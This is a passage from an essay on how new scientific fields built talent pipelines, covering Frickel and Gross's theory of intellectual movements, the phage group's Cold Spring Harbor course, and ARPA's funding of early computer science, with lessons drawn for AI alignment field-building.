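# How New Scientific Fields Built Talent Pipelines, and What AI Alignment Can Learn

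## How sociologists explain the rise of new fields

A new scientific field needs people before it has any regular way of producing them. An established field such as physics has its own degrees, departments and journals. The founders of a new field have to recruit people trained for something else, teach them, find money to employ them, and give them a reason to stay when an older discipline offers a safer career. A field's talent pipeline is the series of steps by which it finds, trains, employs and keeps people. Molecular biologists, computer scientists and bioethicists had to build one in the twentieth century. AI alignment researchers are building one now, much of it outside the universities, in what Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* calls a "parallel universe" with its own training, funding and publishing.

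Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and the research field devoted to it. A typical problem is reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field's ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines with general intelligence could threaten human survival. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a technical agenda of five problems, including reward hacking. Alignment is part of AI safety, a wider field that works to prevent serious harm from AI and also includes evaluation and policy. People disagree about the boundaries of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that any research aimed at reducing harm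 from AI systems should count, and gives evidence that members of the AI safety community often speak and act as if some of this research does not.

Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* notes that many members of that community arrived through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of doing good. An effective altruist with a thousand dollars to donate may well choose a malaria charity over the local museum because the money would help more there. The movement dates from around 2010. Some of its leading writers argue that preventing human extinction should rank very high among good causes because so many people could live in the future, an argument that leads fairly directly to concern about AI.

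The rationalist community is a looser network, centred on the web forum LessWrong, whose members care about reasoning well, including how to weigh evidence and put numbers on uncertain beliefs. They began to worry about advanced AI early, in large part because Yudkowsky did. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which belongs to the same circle. *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a post on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, described the institute as a nonprofit concerned with an "intelligence explosion", in which a few insights quickly produce computers so far beyond human ability that their decisions settle the future. The two communities overlap a good deal. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and threats to human survival have merged into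 one "AI safety epistemic community", which web forums and career advice help to sustain.

### Scholars as a social movement

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) starts from the idea that groups trying to change what scholars study have much in common with groups that march and strike. Frickel and Gross, both sociologists, thought their colleagues had produced many case studies of new fields but few general explanations. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective attempt to advance a research programme "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". Resistance is essential to the definition because people with an uncontroversial idea can pursue it without a movement. Members of a movement knowingly share a programme, and Frickel and Gross call every such movement political because its success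 would shift attention, posts and money away from others. No movement lasts forever. Its members may drift away, or it may succeed and settle into a school of thought, a subfield or a discipline.

Frickel and Gross offer four propositions about when movements emerge and succeed. To illustrate them, suppose some civil engineers want to found a science of maintenance because engineering faculties reward the design of new bridges and hardly anyone studies how old ones wear out.

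Such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status insiders are unhappy with the direction of their own discipline. If the designer of a famous suspension bridge tells a conference that her profession never learned to maintain what it builds, the audience will at least argue with her, whereas it would probably dismiss the same complaint from a doctoral student.

Besides complaints, a movement needs money, jobs and some prestige to share out. Frickel and Gross expect more success when circumstances give a movement access to these resources. For example, a railway company with four hundred ageing viaducts might pay for six research posts, which would give the first recruits to maintenance science somewhere to work. If the company went bankrupt, they would go back to designing bridges, even though their ideas hadn't changed.

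A movement finds recruits in places where its members have sustained contact with people who might join, such as laboratories, departments, conferences and research retreats. Frickel and Gross call these recruitment sites "micromobilization contexts". The more of them a movement can use, the better its chances. A six-week summer school where students inspected a viaduct with two of the founders would do more for maintenance science than a lecture tour, because the students would go home knowing people they could work for.

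Finally, framing means presenting a movement's ideas in terms of the concerns of people in established fields. The maintenance engineers might describe their subject to materials scientists as an unsolved problem in metal fatigue, and to transport economists as a large cost that nobody forecasts. If they instead call bridge design a finished and rather childish subject, they can expect boundary work in return, the things scientists say and do to mark some activities as science and exclude others.

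### How well the theory holds up

None of the four propositions requires the movement to be right. Frickel presented this as a strength when Muehlhauser interviewed him for MIRI's website (*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, 2014). He said that ideas win when their supporters build networks and alliances, and that a good idea is not enough without them. He thought scientists were largely mistaken about this because they like to believe that the best new ideas drive science. His example was American climate policy, where people who denied climate change organised before the scientists did and blocked legislation. A field's rapid growth is therefore some evidence about its organisation, but very little evidence about whether its claims are true.

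Organisation can also improve knowledge. In *Scientific/Intellectual Movements Remedying Epistemic Injustice*, Koskinen and Rolin (2022) use the case of indigenous studies to argue that when the structure of a science leads its members to treat some people unfairly as knowers, a movement can correct the problem, though fair-minded individuals cannot do so alone.

A more damaging criticism is that the theory explains too little. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a blog post on the philosophy of social science, points out that Frickel and Gross insist on specifying the precise mechanisms by which a movement's surroundings shape it, but then discuss very few. The post credits them with sketching some, such as how grievance makes people psychologically ready to join. Women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s, for instance, found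 that the received wisdom did not match their experience. But the post concludes that "general theory" is too grand a name for some generalisations about helpful conditions. This seems right, and it limits the theory's practical use. An organiser who hears that summer schools help would still need to know whether they work through friendship, job offers or the skills they teach in order to design one.

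The theory also has less evidence behind it than the word "general" implies. Frickel and Gross worked from existing case studies, including T. H. Morgan's fruit-fly genetics, which succeeded, and "psychologism" in early twentieth-century German philosophy, which failed. Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies by design do not yield generalisable knowledge, and called for explicitly comparative work. Such work could examine whether movements arise in the same way in different disciplines and countries, and whether they come in waves, as protests do.

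Later scholars have mostly added to the theory without testing it. Frickel listed several additions in 2014, including John Parker and Ed Hackett's work on the role of emotions and Mikaila Arthur's on social movements outside the university that press for change inside it. Arthur's extension fits alignment well, since so many of its members came from such movements. In *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller (2025) studied the "extended evolutionary synthesis", a programme that gives organisms and their environments a larger role in evolution than the gene-centred mainstream does. They interviewed fourteen supporters, all tenured professors, which fits the proposition about high-status insiders. Opponents likened a Royal Society meeting on the programme to a meeting of homeopaths. Frickel and Gross had assumed that intellectual movements are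 rarely contentious in the way that political activism is. Veigl and colleagues found the distinction less clear, though they studied only one movement.

Most comparisons across many fields have come from researchers using computer models and large databases. *Social Dynamics of Science* (2012) presents a model in which new fields arise only because groups of scientists split and merge, with no role for discoveries. The model reproduces several known patterns in how disciplines, authors and publications relate. But a model can reproduce these patterns even if its explanation is wrong, and a fairer test would compare how well social and intellectual causes explain them.

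Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) ran something close to that test in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*. They followed 56,540 new terms, such as "fMRI" and "CRISPR", through the titles and abstracts of journal articles from 1993 to 2016 to see what predicted how many articles would use each term the following year. They tested a hypothesis from Frickel and Gross that an idea spreads further if the same authors keep championing it. The effect was negligible, about 2 percent more articles for an increase of one standard deviation. A similar increase in how consistently authors linked the term to the same established concepts went with 53 percent more articles, and a closer fit with existing research topics went with 25 percent more. Terms whose users collaborated densely with one another appeared in about 15 percent fewer articles.

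These are correlations, but they count against loyal champions as the main explanation. They are more consistent with framing, which is supposed to achieve roughly this kind of fit with what other people already study. But a term is much smaller than a movement, and champions may matter most for winning posts and degree programmes, which would not show up in an abstract.

Sociologists have long held that scientific fields pass through common stages, as Nicholas Mullins argued for molecular biology. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) looked for such stages in about 1.5 million preprints, papers that researchers post online themselves. After they adjusted for when each field peaked and how drawn out its history was, 66 of the 72 fields they analysed followed the same curve, which rose more steeply than it fell. Papers from a field's beginnings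 had two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in its late decline. The early authors had worked in many more fields than the late ones, and were about 8 percent of the way through their own publishing records, compared with 60 percent.

The youth of the early entrants seems to conflict with the idea that eminent insiders start movements, but it does not refute it. Eminent scientists may voice the complaints while their juniors write the papers. Singh and colleagues also measured careers only within the preprint collection, so a senior scientist who started posting late would count as a beginner. The decline partly results from how they chose the sample, because they kept only fields that had peaked at least three years before the data ended.

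### How the question reached alignment

Muehlhauser interviewed the sociologist Frickel for a practical reason, and asked who might one day apply the research to real problems. Frickel named academics who want to change the direction of their field, but admitted that the theory was "still under development" as a recipe for collective action by experts. Three years later Muehlhauser was working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. It had made the risks of advanced AI one of its focus areas and wanted to know how other young fields had grown, so Muehlhauser wrote *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). Members of the alignment community have since written similar histories of their own efforts. *Lessons for building up a cause* sorts those efforts into stages, beginning with producing a shared body of knowledge.

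Muehlhauser searched collections of case studies in the history of philanthropy, asked colleagues for suggestions, and read or skimmed more than fifty book-length histories. Muehlhauser studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly, and warned that the accounts of the other cases were more likely to contain mistakes. Those cases are cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement in the United States, American geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. The account of the conservative legal movement relies on a single admired book because Muehlhauser wanted to spend less than ten hours on the subject.

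The main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. The John A. Hartford Foundation built up geriatrics this way, making 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012, and also worked to get questions about old age into medical licensing exams. Henry Manne, an organiser in law and economics (the application of economic reasoning to legal questions), ran seminars that 40 percent of American federal judges had attended by 1990. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history of the field Muehlhauser followed, thought the networks that grew out of the seminars were a by-product, because judges and professors came for the stimulating teaching and would have been less interested in an event designed to recruit them.

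Muehlhauser also concluded that fields differ enormously in who funds them, how actively donors steer them, and how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort. Neoliberalism relied on a few large funders. Its policies also happened to benefit big business, and Muehlhauser doubted that its methods would work for a movement without such natural patrons. Environmentalism depended far more on small donors, local organisers, and luck. Both cases support Frickel and Gross's claim that resources matter, but they also show that the claim predicts little until someone specifies which resources are needed and who provides them.

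The way Muehlhauser chose cases weakens the claim that the obvious methods often work. One of the starting lists came through an earlier page titled "Philanthropy's Success Stories". Muehlhauser mainly picked candidates that resembled the field of AI risk, as the funder saw it in mid-2016, and candidates with good histories to read. Historians tend to write about fields that lasted, so the report would look much the same if donors had paid for workshops and fellowships in fifty fields and forty had vanished with no written history. The report's only clear cases of stunted growth are cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, and two failures are too few to show what separates them from the successes.

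### What to look for besides growth

Frickel and Gross, like Muehlhauser, mostly explain how movements attract people and gain standing. A field that recruits from a values-driven community, whose members take up the work because of shared moral commitments, could grow fast and still do badly in other respects.

Intellectual diversity is the range of assumptions, methods and research questions that a field actively pursues. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that Ahmed and colleagues saw a risk of monoculture in AI safety. The best evidence for or against a monoculture is what researchers work on and what funders pay for, especially whether any funder supports work that contradicts its own assumptions. Tech Policy Press points to the many countries and disciplines that members of the community come from. That is weaker evidence, because a physicist from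 Brazil and a philosopher from Norway may well think alike if both learned about AI from the same forum.

A field is credible when people outside it are willing to accept its findings and advice. Evidence of credibility therefore has to come from specialists in neighbouring fields who cite or replicate the work, or from officials who act on the advice when they could have chosen other advisers. Praise from within the community and money from donors who already agree don't show that a field is credible. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims. This would help a field deserve trust, but outsiders might still not trust it, as climate scientists discovered.

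A field is durable if it can continue after its founders, first funders and first community have gone. While the founders are still working, the evidence for durability can only be indirect, such as permanent posts, degree programmes, salaries that would survive the loss of the largest donor, and newcomers from outside the original community. Co-authorship may be another sign. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) describes how, early in the life of many fields, scattered groups of co-authors link up into one connected network. Researchers could map that network for alignment, remove the founders and their closest collaborators, and check whether the rest was still connected.

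## Molecular biology: recruits from physics and a summer course

Molecular biologists explain what living cells do in terms of the molecules inside them, especially DNA and proteins. In the 1930s universities had no molecular biology departments, and many of the people who built the field had trained as physicists or chemists. By 1968 a group of British experts could claim that biology was moving as fast as physics had in the first quarter of the twentieth century. Olby (1990) remarks in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* that these experts listed physics, chemistry and mathematics as the disciplines behind molecular biology, but not biology.

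### The Rockefeller Foundation and Max Delbrück

The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity funded by an oil fortune, paid for much of the early work. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of its natural sciences division in 1932 and steered grants towards biological problems that the methods of physics and chemistry might solve. In the foundation's annual report for 1938, Weaver called this work "molecular biology". The historian Lily Kay estimated that the foundation spent about $25 million on it in the United States between 1932 and 1959. The money went to fellowships, research groups such as Linus Pauling's at Caltech in California, and expensive new instruments such as the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them at very high speed.

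Max Delbrück, a German physicist, came to Caltech on a Rockefeller fellowship in 1937. According to Creager's *The paradox of the phage group* (2010), he joined a project there the next year meant to clarify the role of viruses in cancer. The project used bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A single phage enters a bacterium, and half an hour later the bacterium bursts and releases about 200 copies. The experiments were quick and gave numerical results, which suited a physicist who wanted to know how genes copy themselves.

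By the time the fellowship ran out, the war had begun and Delbrück could not easily return to his job in Berlin. *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), part of a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Delbrück, reports that on the foundation's advice he took a low-ranking post as a physics instructor at Vanderbilt University in Nashville. The foundation paid half his salary on condition that half his time was free for biological research. He had no biology students there and recruited only one person, A. H. Doermann, who had just finished a doctorate on the genetics of a mould.

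The other early members joined through letters, visits and shared experiments. Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee also working on phage, reached New York in September 1940 and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Luria, Salvador Edward (Salvatore)*, obtained Rockefeller money too. Luria and Delbrück met that December and agreed to spend the following summer at Cold Spring Harbor, a biological laboratory on Long Island where Delbrück was due to speak at the annual symposium. Luria later thought that probably nobody else at the time saw phage as a way into molecular biology. The two then noticed papers by Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis. Delbrück invited Hershey to Nashville in early 1943, Luria gave a seminar in St. Louis at the end of the year, and the group had three members.

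Luria and Delbrück's most famous experiment shows what the mixture of training made possible. Adding phage to a culture of bacteria kills nearly all the bacteria, but a few survive and have resistant descendants. Either contact with the phage made those few resistant, or they had already mutated. It was hard to tell which, because the only way to find resistant bacteria was to expose them to phage. Luria's idea was to grow many separate cultures from a few cells each, expose them all, and compare the numbers of survivors. If contact causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of acquiring it, and the numbers should vary between cultures only as much as random sampling would produce. If mutations come first, the numbers should vary far more, because a cell that mutated five divisions before the test would leave 32 resistant descendants, while one that mutated just before it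 would leave only itself.

Luria wrote to Delbrück about the idea and received a complete mathematical theory two weeks later. The number of survivors varied between cultures much more than sampling could explain, so the mutations had occurred before the bacteria were exposed to the virus. The paper, published in 1943, gave the first real evidence that bacteria inherit their characteristics through genes, as higher organisms do.

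### The phage treaty and the phage course

Most phage researchers in the early 1940s used viruses and bacteria that they had isolated themselves. If two laboratories disagreed about how fast phages multiplied, they couldn't tell whether one had made a mistake or they had studied different viruses. The National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), from the same memoir, describes the "phage treaty" that Delbrück negotiated in 1944 to solve this problem. Researchers who joined agreed to concentrate on seven phages, called T1 to T7, and a single host, strain B of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. After that, a beginner who measured T2 could compare the answer with other laboratories' results.

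Phage work had aroused some interest among biologists, but very few knew the techniques needed to use the shared organisms. The first phage course ran at Cold Spring Harbor from July 23 to August 11, 1945, and its announcement appears in the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945). Delbrück taught it with two assistants. The laboratory mailed an outline to people who might be interested, warning students to plan no other work during the course. Students spent half a day on experiments on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and half a day discussing their results on the alternate days.

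Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. The arithmetic mattered because a phage stock can contain billions of particles per millilitre. Researchers dilute the stock in steps, spread a measured amount on a layer of bacteria, and count the plaques, which are clear spots where phages have killed the bacteria. For example, if a tenth of a millilitre of a ten-million-fold dilution gives 150 plaques, the original stock held 15 billion phages per millilitre, but an answer that was wrong by a factor of ten would still look reasonable to a student.

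In the first session students prepared a phage stock, counted it, and isolated a new phage from faeces. They also picked out bacteria that had survived infection, grew them for several days, and tested them for resistance to other phages. The central exercise was the one-step growth experiment, which Delbrück had helped to develop. Students infected bacteria and then diluted them so heavily that newly released phages would seldom meet another host. The number of plaques stays level while the phages multiply inside the bacteria, climbs as the bacteria burst, and levels off again. The length of the first level stretch is the time a phage needs to multiply, and the ratio of the second level to the first is the average yield of phages per bacterium.

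Students did a rough version of this experiment in the fifth session and a precise one in the seventh. In the ninth and last session, they infected bacteria with two kinds of phage at once and saw one kind shut out the other. Delbrück had begun work that summer on an unexpected exception to this rule, so the course took newcomers from basic technique to an open problem in three weeks. Several students stayed on for small research projects. Two of them helped show that an electron microscope on loan from the Radio Corporation of America was too small for phage work, since at best 5 percent of its pictures were usable.

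Six people took the first course, including a professor of bacteriology, a graduate student in chemistry and Thorbjörn Sigurgeirsson, an Icelandic physicist on a Rockefeller fellowship. Twelve came in 1946 and fifteen, the most the course could hold, in 1947. The Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1947) lists the physicists Leo Szilard, Aaron Novick and Philip Morrison in the 1947 class. Fourteen more students followed in 1948, including Seymour Benzer from the physics department at Purdue University. The Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1948) calculated that 30 of the first 47 students had been active researchers with doctorates, and that most of the others were graduate students. Only a handful of the 35 students in the surviving lists for 1945, 1947 and 1948 came from physics, though physicists gave the course much of its later fame. The course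 mostly retrained biologists, chemists and medical researchers in a style of work that a physicist had helped to establish.

Former students soon began to recruit others. Karl Gordon Lark recalled in an interview that he visited Szilard and Novick's laboratory several times before they decided he should take the course. He wrote to Milislav Demerec, the director at Cold Spring Harbor, to apply and to ask for a job that would cover the tuition (Lark 2015). Demerec had no jobs but passed the letter to Mark Adams, who was then running the course and accepted Lark. Adams had taken the course in 1946, taught it with Delbrück in 1947 and was in charge of it by 1948.

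Adams also wrote down the methods in a 1950 review of phage techniques. In a preface to Adams's *Bacteriophages* (1959), Delbrück called the review easily the most cited paper in the field and joked that citing it had become "almost like a ritual invocation". A laboratory that had never sent anyone to the Cold Spring Harbor course could follow the same protocols. *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* (Maloy, 2024) argues that published manuals amplified the effect of the courses.

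The phage course ran for 26 consecutive summers and taught well over 400 people. At least 30 of the 130 or so who attended in the first ten years became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is impressive for a three-week course, but it doesn't show how many of them the course recruited. People who give up part of their summer for such a course are already interested, and nobody tracked a similar group who didn't attend. Anyone who judges alignment's training fellowships by their graduates' careers has the same problem. The memoir concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed its students' interest. Delbrück also credited the course with teaching people from neighbouring fields to read the phage literature critically, which helped bring phage research out of its isolation.

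### From a network to a profession

The phage group had no formal membership. "The phage group wasn't much of a group," Delbrück said in an interview for Horace Judson's history of molecular biology, quoted on the website *Phage Takes*. Its members told each other what they were doing and tried not to care who got the credit, a habit Delbrück had copied from the physicist Niels Bohr's circle in Copenhagen. Because the group was so informal, the sociologist Nicholas Mullins had to work out who had belonged to it.

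Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, used the phage group to build a general account of how specialties grow. According to Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012), Mullins traced four kinds of ties between scientists: serious discussion of current research, joint authorship, the training of students, and work in the same laboratory. The pattern of these ties shows which of four stages a specialty has reached.

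Mullins called the first stage a paradigm group, in which two or more established scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way but may not know each other. In a network, scientists communicate regularly in pairs and trios whose membership keeps changing. A cluster is more settled, usually with at least three researchers with doctorates and some graduate students at one or a few institutions, and both members and outsiders often have a name for it. It becomes a specialty when institutions regularly train and recruit people for jobs that belong to the field.

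Other records of the phage group's size fit this sequence reasonably well:

| Date | Measure | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | Researchers who approached phage as molecular biology, in Luria's recollection | 2 |
| End of 1943 | Core of the phage group | 3 |
| 1947 | People at the first phage meeting, in Nashville | 8 |
| 1948 | Total who had taken the phage course | 47 |
| 1958 | Researchers directly engaged in basic phage work, by Delbrück's estimate | about 100 |

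These figures measure different things, so we can't calculate a growth rate from them, but they show that the group could fit around a dinner table for its first few years. The meetings moved to Cold Spring Harbor in 1950 and eventually drew hundreds of people every year.

Mullins thought that most such groups fail, and that those that succeed need a research programme, a place to train students, someone to organise the work, and money. Harvey objects that Mullins supported the general model with only a few unsystematic examples and never analysed how scientists get that money. A smaller problem is that the stages are partly true by definition. If a specialty is a field with regular training and jobs, any field that becomes one must have been less organised before.

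Molecular biologists acquired most of the usual institutions in the 1950s and 1960s. The *Journal of Molecular Biology* began in 1959, edited by the Cambridge crystallographer John Kendrew. The US National Institutes of Health gave universities grants to train graduate students, which made the supply of researchers much less dependent on a summer course. European biologists set up the European Molecular Biology Organization in 1964 to provide fellowships and advanced courses, funded first by the Volkswagen Foundation and later by governments. University departments moved more slowly. *Development of molecular biology at the University of Wisconsin, Madison* (Halvorson, 2007) notes that universities seldom dramatically change the foundations of their departments.

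American molecular biologists still had no society in 1969, and the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1969) recorded their reasons. They were too interested in research to sit on committees, they did not want to offend the societies they already belonged to, and they feared that a new society would prolong work on outdated subjects. They also had the Cold Spring Harbor symposium, where they could expect to see most of their friends and hear the important unpublished results. About 150 people met for ten days at the 1947 symposium on nucleic acids.

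The Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1968) asked whether its summer courses were still worthwhile or whether it should try something more avant-garde. The phage course was replaced by Advanced Bacterial Genetics, which Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, describes as its modern incarnation. By the phage course's later years, universities were teaching much of what it had introduced.

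### Did the funder shape the science?

Historians disagree about how much of this was Weaver's doing and whether he deserves praise for it. In a 1976 article and in *Partners in Science* (1991), Robert Kohler portrayed Weaver as an active manager who chose a neglected area, looked for able people and stayed in close touch with them. Pnina Abir-Am challenged the foundation's reputation in *The Discourse of Physical Power and Biological Knowledge in the 1930s* (1982), arguing that it mainly moved instruments and techniques from physics into biology, which reinforced physicists' higher standing. It also declined to build an institute for a group of theoretically ambitious biologists in Cambridge, whose ideas were arguably more original than much of what it did fund.

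Several historians replied in the same journal two years later. Edward Yoxen doubted that technology transfer was as central to the programme as Abir-Am thought. Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Pauling and William Astbury, who used X-rays to study the structure of fibres such as wool.

In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), Kay made the broader argument that the foundation's officers and leading scientists shared an outlook, and that grants rewarded people who studied life as molecular mechanisms over people who studied whole organisms and their surroundings. She did not think the officers dictated results. They had begun the 1930s with an agenda they called the "science of man", and hoped that rigorous biology would eventually help explain and control human behaviour. Some of this hope came from eugenics, whose older and cruder forms were losing scientific respect. Kohler gave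 these social aims much less weight, and treated grants as bargains in which scientists also got what they wanted.

Delbrück's case fits parts of both accounts. The foundation paid half a physicist's salary on the condition that he had time for biology, and it seems to have let him choose his own problem. Neither the fluctuation experiment nor the phage treaty served a plan to control human behaviour. But Kay's argument is mainly about whom the foundation chose to fund, so Delbrück's freedom after the grant does not answer it. A foundation that prefers to support physicists will get a biology that physicists find interesting, even if it leaves them alone afterwards. To test this, historians would need to compare successful applicants with those Weaver turned down, as Abir-Am did for the Cambridge group.

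The Rockefeller Foundation also helped fund nearly every step of the phage group's early history. Besides supporting Delbrück and Luria, the foundation had given Cold Spring Harbor at least $5,000, and the laboratory's accounts for 1945 include a $12,000 Rockefeller fund for the symposium. Creager points out that the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which raised money to fight polio, and the American Cancer Society also supported virus research generously before the federal government paid for much basic biomedical science. The polio foundation funded Delbrück's phage project after he returned to Caltech, even though phages infect only bacteria.

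### Structure and information

The phage group liked to tell the history of molecular biology as its own. When its members published a volume of memoirs for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday in 1966, Kendrew complained in a review that they had left out half the story. He distinguished an informational school, which included the phage group, from a structural school, which included him. Members of the informational school asked how genes store and copy instructions, and tried to find the rules by crossing organisms and counting the offspring. They could do much of this without knowing what a gene was made of. The structural school, based mainly in Britain and at Caltech, used X-rays to work out the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules, and expected the shapes to explain what the molecules did.

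The two schools needed different skills and equipment, and largely trained their own students. They were also based in different places and had more than one source of money, so neither had to persuade the other that its approach was right. James Watson moved between them. He was a student in Luria's laboratory at Indiana University and spent the summer of 1948 at Cold Spring Harbor, working on phages damaged by X-rays. He later went to Copenhagen on a fellowship, which his funders cut short because he left for Cambridge to learn about structure. Creager notes that the polio foundation then gave him another fellowship, thanks to Delbrück's strong backing. In 1953 Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, partly from X-ray evidence that Rosalind Franklin and her colleagues in London had produced. The structure immediately suggested how genes might copy themselves, the question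 that had drawn Delbrück to phage.

The phage treaty reduced intellectual diversity. All seven of its phages destroy the bacteria they infect, so researchers who kept to the treaty could not study lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium and passes to its descendants. Adams's book describes lysogeny as a recent rediscovery that had sent phage research in new directions. François Jacob and Élie Wollman of the Pasteur Institute in Paris wrote the chapter on it. Using a common set of organisms made results comparable within the phage group, and the field as a whole could tolerate the narrower focus partly because researchers elsewhere had not adopted the same set.

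### Which propositions the case supports

Frickel and Gross expect movements to begin with high-status insiders who are unhappy with their field, and the phage group fits this badly. Delbrück was a junior physics instructor, Luria was a newly arrived refugee, and neither had any standing in American biology. Demerec comes closest to the insider they describe. He was an established geneticist who had switched from fruit flies to bacteria and phages, and he had a laboratory they could use. Perhaps outsiders can start a movement if one such insider gives them access to the field.

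There is better evidence for framing. The announcement of the first course presented phages to virus researchers as models of other viruses, and to geneticists as a tool for studying mutation in bacteria. This probably helped to attract both students and polio money, so the effects of framing and funding are hard to separate. It did not persuade everyone. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who had contributed a paper to the 1947 symposium, later dismissed molecular biology as the practice of biochemistry without a licence.

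Money and recruitment sites have the strongest support, and events at Cold Spring Harbor in 1947 suggest that a movement needs both. Early that year the laboratory received a grant from the US Public Health Service to revive its old biophysical research, which had dealt with the effects of X-rays on chemicals in solution. It postponed the project because biochemists were in such demand that its offers did not attract them. That summer the phage course was full. The course had cost very little to start, in a laboratory whose entire income for 1945 was $27,984, including $120 from summer tuition. The comparison is not quite fair, because a permanent job is harder to fill than a place on a three-week course. But by the end of that summer Delbrück had taught three courses in phage research, mostly to people trained in other fields, while the X-ray project needed people who were already experts,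 and they were scarce.

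## Computer science: public money, new departments and the pull of industry

Unlike phage research, which Max Delbrück could teach with bacteria, glassware and a borrowed laboratory, early computer research needed machines that only governments and a few large companies could afford. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the American government supplied about three-quarters of the money for computing between 1945 and 1960, mainly for Cold War purposes such as designing nuclear weapons and tracking bombers. Nobody in government planned to found a discipline. The Office of Naval Research probably came closest, because it paid for mathematical work, conferences and publications. In 1947, members of its staff also helped found the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which later became the field's main professional society.

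Air defence produced the first large training programme. The SAGE system used computers to combine radar reports from across North America, and in 1955 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, agreed to write much of its software. RAND's training division soon outgrew the rest of the institute and became a separate nonprofit, the System Development Corporation (SDC). By 1963 SDC had trained more than 10,000 people, of whom 6,000 had left for other employers. One participant recalled that SDC did not oppose this recruiting or match higher salary offers, because part of its role was "to be a university for programmers". A company that had to earn a profit would have had good reason to train fewer people or try harder to keep them.

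### Licklider's office at ARPA

SDC trained people to write programs, but a research field also needs people who can find new problems. Much of the money for training them came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In 1962 ARPA opened an Information Processing Techniques Office under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist. Most people then used a computer by handing over a stack of punched cards and coming back later for the results. Licklider wanted people and computers to work on problems together, and had made the case for this in a 1960 paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis". The National Research Council reports that within two years of the office opening, ARPA was giving computer science more money than all other federal agencies combined.

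The office's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970. Its programme managers could fund a large group for several years without peer review, and had to convince only the head of the office and the director of ARPA. Most of these groups were at a few universities, especially the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

Project MAC at MIT received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. Its main aim was to improve time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have the machine alone, but it also gave about $1 million to artificial intelligence. Licklider chose MIT because people there were already working on many parts of computing. He justified the project to the military as research on command and control, which is how commanders gather information and give orders, though he hoped to change how people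 thought about computers in general. This fits Frickel and Gross's proposition about framing well, since the same project appealed to generals and to researchers who had no interest in air defence.

The grants also paid for a talent pipeline. Because contracts ran for several years, graduate students could count on support through their doctorates. ARPA held annual meetings where its researchers presented and argued about results, and separate conferences for graduate students. These were recruitment sites in Frickel and Gross's sense, and they had an advantage over a summer course because the students already had salaries and computers to go back to. ARPA funded so few universities that most graduates couldn't expect to build careers at one of them. The National Research Council thinks this spread ARPA's methods faster, as graduates took them to other universities and to companies, though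 the agency may not have intended it.

Licklider chose his own successor, the computer graphics researcher Ivan Sutherland. Robert Taylor, who followed Sutherland, said he had "heartily subscribed" to Licklider's vision. An office run this way can support a neglected idea for a decade, but can also ignore a rival idea for as long. Computer science had some protection against this because the Office of Naval Research gave small contracts to people ARPA had not yet noticed, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of basic research, supported individuals at many more universities.

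The military framing became a liability during the Vietnam War. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Some programme managers thought they would only have to rewrite their project descriptions, and many probably did little more. But ARPA began to favour work with quicker applications, and in 1975 the Pentagon's funding for mathematics and computer science fell to its lowest level in two decades. NSF's computing office raised its basic research budget from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, partly offsetting the loss. By 1977 an NSF section was the largest federal funder of basic research in computer science. The field could withstand cuts by its first big funder because NSF already knew it well and had different reasons for funding it.

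### From computing centres to departments

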